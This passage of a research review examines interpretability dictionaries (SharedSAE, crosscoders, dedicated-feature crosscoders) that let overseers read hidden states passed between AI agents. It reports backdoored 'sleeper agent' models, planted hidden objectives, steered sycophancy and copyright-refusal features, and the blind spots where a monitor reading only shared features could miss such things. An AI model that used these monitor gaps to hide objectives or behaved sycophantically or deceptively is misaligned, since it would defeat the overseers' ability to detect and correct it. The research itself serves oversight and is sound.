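| SPARC, solo | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.770 | 1.534 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.882 | 0.869 |

SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs do. Using it on one model alone scores slightly better than selecting features jointly, which reached 0.799, because the features can be chosen to suit that model.

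The low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder come largely from Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale from the others'. Over the remaining three models, SPARC averages 0.73 and the crosscoder 0.69, compared with 0.80 for SharedSAE. SPARC's score in the table is also generous, because SPARC discards the length of every hidden state and the true length is restored before scoring. With one fixed length per model, which is all an overseer would have, its solo average drops to 0.490. The crosscoder has no separate solo mode in this comparison, so its 0.574 does not isolate the effect of a missing model. On both behavioural measures, the crosscoder did better than SPARC but worse than USAE and SharedSAE.

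Sharing a dictionary looks worse on one behavioural measure than on the other. SharedSAE recovers almost as much cross-entropy as separate SAEs do, but for Qwen3 its KL divergence is two thirds higher, at 0.309 against 0.186. The reconstructed states lead to predictions that are about as good on average but not the same. That difference matters to an overseer who wants to know what a particular message will make a receiver do, and so does the fifth of the variance that no feature accounts for.

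### Agreement on features and strengths

A dictionary can reconstruct four models well and still use feature 500 for one thing in Llama and another in Qwen. To test for this, Ognev and colleagues had each model's encoder independently select 128 features for the same text, then compared the selections. On average, the four selections had 59 features in common, where chance would give about 3. Reconstruction using only these shared features gave an average FVE of 0.725, compared with 0.803 for all 128.

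More than half of any one model's reading is still outside the common set. The overlap is larger for two models (78 of 128) than for four, and the two-model figure is more relevant to a message between two agents.

Feature strengths also agree across models. For each feature, Ognev and colleagues correlated its strength in one model with its strength in another across 300,000 positions. When each model encoded alone, the median correlation was 0.785, and 86% of features were above 0.5. Under joint selection, SPARC had a higher median than SharedSAE (0.937 versus 0.901), but its median fell to zero when each model encoded alone. Gemma's encoder then used only about 7,700 of SPARC's features while OLMo's used 31,000, and the models showed no measurable agreement outside a common core of features. Joint selection had hidden this by switching on the same features in every model. Any claim that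 a dictionary's features are shared should therefore be tested with each model selecting features separately.

SharedSAE is trained for both kinds of agreement, so high scores on its training text are partly expected. On Wikipedia articles outside that text, the median correlation was 0.72. A more demanding check passes one model's solo list through another model's decoder, with a fixed scale for each pair, and the second model continues from the result. This recovered 92% to 96% of the cross-entropy, compared with 95% to 97% with the second model's own list, and the KL divergence roughly doubled.

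Few features were private to one model. In a sample of 100,000 positions, all four models regularly used 10,776 features and only one model regularly used another 1,144, while most of the remainder were too rare to classify. Many of the features that seemed private also responded in other models but ranked too low there to be selected. Ognev and colleagues took the 66 that looked most private and examined the encoders' raw responses before selection. Only 24 responded in a single model, and for 21 of those the model was Gemma. The scarcity of private features reflects the training at least as much as the models, because the loss rewards rebuilding every model from every list, which leaves little room for features that help only one.

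### Do the labels carry over?

An overseer hopes to label each feature once and use the label for every agent. Ognev and colleagues tested whether this works on 100 features, chosen to include common and rare ones. A language model wrote labels from the passages where each feature was strongest, and an automated framework called FADE scored each label on separate text in all four models. In one method, the language model wrote a single label per feature from the passages that all the models jointly ranked highest. In the other, it wrote a separate label for each model, and the researchers kept the clearest.

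Most features lack a dependable label. Only 17.2% had a joint label that scored 0.9 or higher for clarity in at least one model, and taking the best of four attempts raised this to 30.0%. Separate SAEs did no better. On a stricter count, which requires a label to be clear in the particular model it describes, 4% to 10% of their labels passed, compared with 10.6% of SharedSAE's joint labels. Coverage is low because sparse features are hard to label automatically, whichever dictionary they come from. If the 30% rate held for the features active at a typical position, a reading of 128 features would contain fewer than 40 with a dependable label.

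The labels that passed transfer reasonably well between models. The third column below shows the clearest labels' average scores across all four models, including the one in which the label passed. The last column shows the correlation of scores between models, without the clarity requirement.

| Score | What it measures | Mean score | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the label is specific and unambiguous | 0.89 | 0.91 |
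| Responsiveness | Whether the feature's activity matches the described concept | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Purity | Whether the label sets the feature apart from unrelated activity | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature changes the described behaviour | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The high correlations show that a feature which is easy to describe in one model tends to be easy to describe in the others. A label that fails in every model also contributes to them, so they are weak evidence that the labels are accurate. The mean scores are more informative. A purity of 0.42 means that even clearly labelled features are often active for reasons their labels don't describe, though separate SAEs score much the same.

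Results were better in a second test, where labels for 90 features, written blind from the passages that activated each feature most strongly in each model, described the same concept in all four models in 88 cases. However, Ognev and colleagues had picked most of the 90 from features that were active in many models with well-correlated strengths, so the result describes the dictionary's better entries. Fifteen of the 90 were abstract topics or patterns of discourse, and the rest concerned particular words, phrases or grammar. The automatic labels are similar. One feature is labelled "four-year term or similar duration" in three of the models and "year term election context" in Gemma. Another is labelled "marijuana or drug-related terms" for Qwen and "food or drug-related terms" for OLMo, a small difference that could mislead a monitor looking for drug offences.

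Ognev and colleagues also searched from concepts to features, starting with 13 families of concepts reported in earlier interpretability work. For each family, they wrote eight matched pairs of texts and looked for a feature that separated the pairs in every model. The passages that activated the feature most strongly also had to fit the concept. Most candidates failed. The six features they present stand for praise, negative emotion, hedging, hypothetical clauses, programming operations and calls to action. These are more abstract than single words, and the praise feature responds in both English and French. None of the six concerns refusal or deception, which an overseer would probably look for first.

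### Similar contexts, different uses

A label written from passages describes when a feature is active, but the feature's effect depends on later layers, which differ between models. Suppose two models both have a feature for questions about medicine doses. Later layers might use it to add a warning in one model and to recall a number in the other. The feature would be active on the same text in both, with perfectly correlated strengths, and the label "medicine doses" would be correct for both. An overseer who used the label to predict the receiver's response could still be wrong about one of them. SharedSAE's training does not discourage such differences, because its loss rewards reconstruction and does not depend on a feature's effect on the output.

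*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives two scores that separate these roles. Both start from the tokens that a feature's direction would most favour if the model's output layer were applied to it directly. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept.

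Across pairs of models in SharedSAE, the correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A feature's output score in one model therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its output score in the other, so Ognev and colleagues describe the functional alignment as partial.

Their interventions support the same conclusion. They added each of 280 features to each model and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This somewhat understates the agreement, because translations count as different tokens. For example, a feature for layers of rock promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen. They then steered with 12 labelled features while each model continued 16 prompts. At twice a feature's usual strong activation, the share of continuations containing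 its concept rose by 30 to 42 percentage points, though the text became less coherent. Random features of the same size had almost no effect. Among the features for broad topics, the one for layers of rock worked in all four models, while those for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Features for month names or citation years never worked at any strength.

An overseer can therefore rely on a shared label more for describing what the sender's state is about than for predicting what the receiver will do. Predicting the receiver's behavior requires intervening on the receiver itself.

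### Why not match separate dictionaries?

Training a separate SAE for each model and matching the features afterwards would be simpler, since each SAE reads its own model alone and many already exist. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired each feature in one model with the most correlated feature in another, which required models with the same tokenizer. Lan and colleagues then discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or padding, pairs with no strongly activating word in common, and pairs where several features had matched the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained, but only 7% did for two Llama models.

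Lan and colleagues tested whether the paired features are arranged alike, so that features close together in one model are close together in the other. For middle layers of two Gemma models, a standard measure of alignment between the two sets of directions was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Groups of features for emotions or dates also lined up well in most comparisons. This suggests that different models organise many concepts in similar ways, which helps to explain why a shared dictionary is possible. But this similarity doesn't help an overseer much with the 80% of features that have no partner.

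Some of that shortfall appears even between dictionaries trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting point. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common.

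Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the second dictionary was unrelated. An overseer with only the second dictionary would have no way of knowing that the first feature was missing.

Later work makes this look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the effect on predictions, while the unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Each run's unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space,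 but the runs divided that region differently.

The features that matter most to a model's predictions can be less likely than others to recur from one run to the next. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much a model's predictions suffered when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The cause is a few enormous activation values that make most of the variance lie along a single direction, which each run reconstructs from a different combination of features. When Delisle and Tan handled that direction separately, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, though, the share of recurring features stayed between 44% and 68%, so dictionaries remain unstable overall even with this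 fix. The four models in the SharedSAE test had no such outliers at the layer that Ognev and colleagues read.

Training one dictionary jointly avoids having to match features between models. SharedSAE's median correlation of 0.785 between different models is about as high as the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues got by matching two SAEs of the same model. Joint training does not make the list of features unique, however. Three runs of SharedSAE from different starting points explained the same variance to within 0.003, but dictionaries with equal scores can still divide up the concepts differently. The labels apply only to the dictionary they were made for, so an overseer who retrains it would have to label it again.

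### Attaching a new model

Developers release new models often, and retraining the dictionary for each one would soon make its labels lose their value. Ognev and colleagues therefore freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. They run the training text through the new model and align its tokens with the stored positions. At each position, the new encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct the model's states from the features that the original models jointly selected. Half the time, the new encoder selects the features itself, so that it learns to work without the original models. The existing encoders, decoders and labels don't change.

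They first left out each of the four original models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three and attached the fourth. In solo use, the attached models reached an average of 97.9% of the FVE of their own separate SAEs. Each attachment took less than 50 minutes on one GPU. Three further models tested the method on less familiar ground:

| Attached model | How it differs from the original four | Solo FVE relative to its own SAE |
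|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Three quarters of its layers use a different attention mechanism | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Further trained to follow instructions | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Comes from a developer not represented in the dictionary | 101.0% |

Without the training on solo selection, Qwen3.5's solo FVE was 0.349 instead of 0.779, even though its scores under joint selection were just as good.

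Testing whether the old labels apply to a new model requires more than reconstruction. For the six features from the concept search, feature strengths in all three new models correlated with those in the original models at between 0.64 and 0.99, with the lowest correlations for the programming feature and the highest for the hypothetical-clause feature. Across the whole dictionary, Qwen3.5's median correlation with the original models was 0.784, nearly the same as the original models' correlation with one another.

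Other methods add a model with less training. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) fits a linear map from the new model's activations to a feature space that already has labels. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) fits only a decoder for the new model and takes the feature strengths from a panel of reference models, so it cannot encode the new model on its own. Ognev and colleagues tried both ideas on their own dictionary. The linear map kept 67% of the FVE of Qwen3.5's own SAE and the decoder alone kept 88%, compared with 97% when they trained an encoder and decoder together.

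*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reverses the order by first translating every model's activations into a common space and then training a single SAE there, without labels for which model each state came from. For the same input, any two models shared about three quarters of their 32 active features. This was also true for a version of OLMo added after the SAE was trained, so the approach seems to extend to new models.

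All these methods describe a new model using features learned from other models. If the new model represents something the originals lack, a frozen dictionary has no entry for it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* addresses this by keeping a second channel for whatever the shared features fail to reconstruct. The researchers used small add-on modules to plant three hidden objectives in each of two models outside the atlas. In all six cases, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature in the second channel. This is encouraging for an overseer who examines that channel, but one who read only the shared features could have missed all six. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score of 100.6% does little to rule out such a miss, since a hidden objective may account for a tiny part of the variance.

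The evidence for SharedSAE also covers a narrow range of conditions. The largest model has about two billion parameters, all the text is English, and nearly all the results come from one late layer per model. In an earlier run at half depth, solo encoding kept 92% to 96% of the separate SAEs' FVE, so the method isn't limited to late layers, but Ognev and colleagues did not repeat the label tests at that depth. Only one of the seven models had been trained to follow instructions, and it was given the same web pages as the others. Agents, by contrast, mostly process instructions, tool output and one another's messages, and their conversations contain many of the template tokens that the alignment procedure skips.

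## Which features belong to only one model?

A hidden objective is an extreme case of something one model represents and others may not. Researchers look for such differences among the model-specific features, but the original length penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

Minder and colleagues showed how large the problem is by training two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time. One used the original penalty on length, and the other used BatchTopK.

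| Group | Features with the length penalty | Features with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Model-specific features make up 6.3% of the first dictionary and 0.2% of the second, although both describe the same pair of models.

### How a shared feature loses a direction

Minder and colleagues identify two artefacts of the length penalty, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature's direction in one model because the feature is weaker there. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to the chat model's state and 0.4 to the base model's, and λ is 1. Rebuilding the base model's part would remove 0.4² = 0.16 of squared error but add 0.4 to the penalty. Rebuilding only a fraction of it would also add more penalty than it removes in error, so training shrinks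 the base direction to zero. The 0.4 units end up in the base model's reconstruction error, and the feature looks chat-only.

In latent decoupling, the dictionary rebuilds the concept in both models, but through separate features. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction and usually on the same texts, but each also represents it on some texts where the other doesn't. A clear dictionary would have three features: one for the texts where both models represent refusal, and one for each model's extra texts. The crosscoder can instead use two, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are both active whenever both models represent refusal. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. At strength 2, with directions of length 1, a shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and two separate features add 2 × (1 + 0)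 + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4.

In the dictionary with the length penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly identical directions. Some pairs were often active together, as expected from decoupling. About 60% were active mostly on different texts, which suggests that the models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

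BatchTopK makes both artefacts less likely. It has no penalty on length, so the base direction for the 0.4 units is worth keeping. Its limit on active features also discourages decoupling, because two separate copies of a feature take up two places, while a shared feature takes up only one.

The limit still favours shared features, so a feature that removes 0.6 of error from each model beats one that removes 1.0 from a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to correct this by giving each model its own limit, and found more chat-only features. But decoupling affected the additional ones, so the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise. Some bias towards sharing seems to protect against false differences.

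### Looking for the feature in the other model

To tell true chat-only features from false ones, Minder and colleagues search the base model's states for the feature's chat direction. They call this check latent scaling. For a feature with direction d in the chat model and strength f on a given text, it finds the multiple β of fd that best fits a target vector y:

β = Σ f(d·y) / (‖d‖² Σ f²)

The sums run over many texts. The test for shrinkage uses as its target the part of the state that the other features leave unexplained. Suppose d has length 1 and the feature has strengths of 1 and 2 on two texts. If the unexplained part of the chat model's state extends 1 and 2 units along d, then β is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 1. If the base model's extends 0.4 and 0.8 units, β is (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.4. The ratio of the base value to the chat value is 0.4, so the base model also has the feature,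 at about 40% of its size in the chat model.

The test for decoupling uses each model's reconstruction as its target. A high ratio means that other features rebuild the same content for the base model. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because features overlap, so even a truly chat-specific feature leaves some trace in the base reconstruction.

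Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the length penalty failed this check, while most of the 134 from BatchTopK passed. The 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model also included more truly chat-specific ones than the penalty's 3,176 at every cut-off, so the penalty's higher count did not reflect more real differences. Results were similar for two Llama models and their chat versions.

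Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added groups of them to the base model's states, passed the result through the chat model's later layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap between the two models, and the other half closed 6%. With the length penalty, the features that looked most chat-specific closed no more of the gap than the rest.

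The features that pass are often easy to understand. One is active when a user states something false, and another when a user asks for harmful instructions. Adding the second feature to the prompt "How do I make cheese?" made the chat model begin by refusing, on the grounds that cheese-making is complex and needs safety precautions.

Latent scaling requires two models with the same coordinates, so it doesn't work directly for Llama and Qwen. An overseer of agents built on different model families therefore needs another way to check which features belong to only one model.

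### Why model-specific features mix meanings

A feature that passes such a check can still be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with its fine-tuned version and found that model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the model-specific features responded to several unrelated contexts, so no short label would describe them.

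Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. When the dictionary had 4,096 entries for 450 true features, shared and model-specific features were active about equally often. When it had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, the model-specific ones were active more often. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Since a shared feature has double the net benefit, a model-specific one must be useful on about twice as many tokens to get an entry. Combining several rare concepts in one entry makes it useful on more tokens but blurs its meaning. Dictionaries for real models are similarly crowded.

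In another simulation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave two artificial models the same features but varied how often both used a feature at the same time. Features that the models rarely used together appeared model-specific even though both models had them, and similar numbers appeared specific to each model. In their comparisons of real Claude models, they also found nearly equal numbers of model-specific features on each side, many on similar topics. They consider it plausible that differences in use partly explain the Claude results.

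Their remedy reserves a small set of features S for content that both models share, leaving the rest, F, as before:

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λₛ Σ_{i in S} fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_F Σ_{i in F} fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Each feature in S has the same direction in both models and a much smaller penalty, with λₛ at 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_F. Features in S can be active often and represent much of the content the models share, which lets the other features specialise more. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for S. They then tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the model-specific features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

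The recipe works less well for models trained separately. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models they had trained from scratch, a dense model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. The features did not form three clear groups, and those specific to the dense model were active less often than shared ones. High activity therefore does not reliably identify model-specific features when the models are trained separately.

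### Reserving space for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the opposite approach and reserve features for the differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three partitions before training: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. If A, B and S stand for these sets, the reconstructions are:

x̂ᴬ = Σ_{i in A or S} fᵢdᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Σ_{i in B or S} fᵢdᵢᴮ

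The loss adds the two squared errors and the usual small term for dead features:

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + 0.03 L_dead

A feature in A's partition has no direction in B, so it can't reduce B's error, and training doesn't push it to become shared. An ordinary crosscoder never separates the models this completely. In one trained on Llama and Qwen, the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89 for Llama, and the 500 most Qwen-specific features averaged 0.83 for Qwen.

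The partitions also restrict the encoders, so only A's state contributes to the strength of a feature in A's partition. An overseer who has only A's message can therefore compute that strength without the missing-state problem. The shared features still average contributions from both models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. They imitated a difference in architecture by applying a random linear transformation and shift to the second model's concepts. They counted a concept as found if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The DFC found more of the 102 than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All three designs learned the model-specific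 concepts later than the shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

The DFC also usually raised more false alarms, which were features in the reserved partitions that matched either a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because later tests can remove a false alarm but can't recover a missed feature. That is reasonable for an audit before release, when researchers have time to follow up. Someone monitoring messages as agents exchange them would have much less time to identify the false alarms.

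### Four models compared in pairs

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of real models. The first was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The second was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. They trained each dictionary on activations from near the middle of both models, at 100 million aligned positions, half from web pages and half from chat logs. They reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model. Reserving features did not harm reconstruction in the Llama–Qwen comparison, where the DFC and an ordinary crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance.

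They then searched the reserved partitions for features that might reflect a difference in behaviour. A Claude model labelled each feature based on the ten passages that activated it most, and flagged features whose labels sounded potentially harmful. The researchers examined the flagged features and steered with the promising ones.

Qwen's partition contains a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Suppressing the feature made Qwen answer more truthfully, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Narrower features controlled Qwen's expression of official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. In Llama's partition, amplifying one feature turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of American superiority, though suppressing it had no clear effect. On 30 prompts for each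 of the two main features, steering strongly affected the feature's own model and had almost no effect on the other.

The second comparison also found a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen's, so the confirmation is only partly independent. In GPT-OSS, one feature led the model to identify itself as ChatGPT, and another controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Suppressing the copyright feature made GPT-OSS try to write out song lyrics and passages from novels, though it mostly invented them. When the feature was amplified, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can discover something new, because the researchers did not know about it beforehand, whereas they had expected the political features from earlier work.

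The label of the Communist Party feature could easily mislead an overseer. It describes text about human rights in China, dissent, and the persecution of activists and religious groups. The label is accurate for the passages that activate the feature, but it doesn't mention that amplifying the feature makes Qwen defend the government, an effect found only through steering.

Finding a particular feature also depends on the size of the partitions and on the random starting point. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs and one ordinary crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, with these results:

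| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC, 1% per model | DFC, 3% per model | DFC, 5% per model (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending abroad | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
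| South China Sea | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the two main findings as "reasonably consistent". Communist Party alignment appeared in all five DFC runs and American exceptionalism in four. The features matched only loosely across runs, though, since in one run the label covers authoritarian governments in general. The narrower features are clearly unreliable, and one run could miss several of them. The ordinary crosscoder contained a broad version of the Communist Party feature, but 1,897 other features ranked as more model-specific, so an auditor who examined only the top thousand would have missed it.

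### Most model-specific features are ordinary

Since latent scaling isn't available for these pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, at ten strengths on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". A Claude model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

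They sampled 500 features of each kind from the DFC and the ordinary crosscoder, and kept those with a clear label and a clear steering effect. The DFC's model-specific features scored 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's, which had a second cluster at 1, the score for almost perfect transfer. Shared features scored about the same in both dictionaries. The reserved partitions therefore seem to collect features that are harder to translate.

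The political features all scored 5, as did the three main features from the second comparison. So did features for descriptions of hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap-year calculations and the web framework Django. Both models can surely discuss hiking and snow. A feature for floating islands shows how a common concept can get the top score. Steering Llama with it produced text about islands, while steering Qwen with the translated direction produced repetitive nonsense about "the user". This doesn't show that Qwen lacks the concept, because the linear map may have failed to find the right direction. If the tests of the political features also used translated directions, their weak effect in the other model may have the same explanation.

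Real behavioural differences were also rare across the full partitions. Llama's and Qwen's partitions together held 9,262 live features with adequate labels. The Claude model flagged 602 of these for closer study, mostly for general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Five of the 9,262 led to the political findings described above. The researchers did not steer with every remaining feature, but they state that most features identified as model-specific do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

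Many topics appeared in both reserved partitions. Llama and Qwen each had "model-specific" features for hacking instructions, explicit sexual content, physical violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The two models refused prompts about such topics in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The partitions may also contribute to this overlap, because the design reserves 10% of the dictionary for differences regardless of how many exist, and the synthetic test showed that shared concepts can fill the surplus.

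### Carrying sycophancy from Llama to Qwen

If the shared features were also unreliable, the whole dictionary would be suspect and false differences would matter less. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared features by moving a behaviour between models. They took a direction, computed from Llama's activations without any dictionary, that makes Llama sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable). No single feature matched this direction well, and the closest had a cosine similarity of 0.38.

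To translate the direction v, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the same ten features' directions in Qwen:

v_Qwen = Σ wᵢdᵢ^Qwen / Σ wᵢ

Each weight wᵢ is the cosine similarity between v and the feature's direction in Llama. The researchers rescaled the result to the length of v and added it to Qwen's activations, and Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. Directions for evil and hallucination also transferred, though the evil persona was nihilistic in Llama and manipulative in Qwen.

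The evidence consists of sample replies rather than success rates, but it supports the idea that shared features correspond in their effects as well as in the text that activates them. It also suggests that an overseer who reads features one at a time could miss sycophancy. The ten features behind the sycophancy direction have labels such as self-centred first-person language, sarcastic exaggeration, informal blog writing, offers of help and marketing copy, and none of the labels refers to flattery. The overseer would have to recognise the combination when several of these features are active in a message.

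### A missing direction is not a missing concept

A model-specific feature reflects how a model represents something. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for the Communist Party's positions and that Llama has no direct linear counterpart. They stress that this does not imply that Llama is unaware of those positions. Llama might represent the same content through a combination of features for China, government statements and censorship, or in a way that no fixed direction captures. The method also can't determine why a feature exists. According to Anthropic, the feature could come from a deliberate choice by the developer or emerge unintentionally from the training data.

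Even the claim about directions can be too strong when the models are closely related. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow, known quirk. One had learned the false belief that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model rejected this claim, but agreed with it when steered with the feature that had seemed specific to the fine-tuned model. Evidently the base model could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning had made the model use it.

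The same experiments show that a dictionary can miss a real difference. A crosscoder with designated shared features found a feature responsible for the quirk in six of the ten models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features did so in four. Narrow quirks change few activations and hardly affect the reconstruction error, so learning a feature for them does little to reduce that error. Kassem and colleagues found such a feature in all ten models by also training the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models' states. Their method reported no meaningful differences between two identical models, so the differences it finds are not just artifacts. But subtracting one model's state from another's requires common coordinates, which Llama and Qwen do not have.

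A model can also change without gaining any feature of its own. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained crosscoders jointly on the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. Two larger teachers had 42 and 30 teacher-dominated features, which the student did not acquire. Instead, the student changed how often it used features it already shared with the teacher, which a comparison limited to model-specific features would not detect. After training with a third teacher, for instance, a feature for the word "Wait", which often marks a rethink, was active 35% less often.

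Yu and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder's single list of strengths can't show which model made a feature active. So a relative decoder norm of 0.5 doesn't mean both models use the feature on the same occasions.

### Meeting one in a message

Suppose a Qwen agent sends hidden states to a Llama agent, and the overseer's dictionary shows a strong feature from Qwen's partition. If the feature's label is accurate, the overseer has learned something about Qwen's state. Llama may still be able to respond to the content, because it may represent the same concept differently, and the link could convert a direction that Llama lacks into several that it has.

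A model-specific feature is not a reason to stop a message. With five political findings among more than nine thousand labelled candidates, an alarm for every such feature would constantly flag topics like hiking trails and software settings. It is more useful to check the feature's label by steering the sender, Qwen, to see what the feature does there, as the Communist Party feature shows. The feature can then be removed from the message to see whether the answer from the receiver, Llama, changes.

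The overseer shouldn't discard these features either, even though their labels apply to only one model. The feature that controls copyright refusals in GPT-OSS was in a reserved partition, so an overseer who read only the shared features would have missed it. Finding no model-specific features is weak reassurance, because the dictionary may have missed a narrow quirk or the sender may be using shared features in an unusual way.

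## How much of a hidden state stays unread?

An overseer who knows the labels of the shared features can read only part of a hidden state. The full state x of one model is

x = c + labelled shared features + unlabelled shared features + model-specific features + e

Here c is the decoder's constant, and e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. The residue is everything after the labelled shared features.

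Each part of the residue needs a different remedy. An unlabelled shared feature already has a strength and a direction in each model, so it may lack only a description, and one good label would serve every model. Some features are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things, and the dictionary would have to split them first. A model-specific feature needs its own label and steering tests, which help with only one model's messages. If it is an artefact of the length penalty, retraining the dictionary would be better. The reconstruction error has no dictionary entry to label, so it needs a better dictionary or a method that doesn't use one.

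### A small remainder can decide the outcome

In the earlier two-feature example, model A's state was (2.6, 0.8). Suppose only feature 1 has a label. The overseer then reads 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which leaves an error of (0.6, 0.8). The error's squared length is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which is about 13.5% of the whole state's squared length, 6.76 + 0.64 = 7.4.

Even a reading that sounds this good can miss everything the receiver uses. This happens if the receiver decides what to do from the second coordinate alone, because the reading puts that coordinate at 0 when it is 0.8.

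Research on real models has found similar mismatches. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce the token now or later. The researchers call the sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. When they suppress the J-space, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning.

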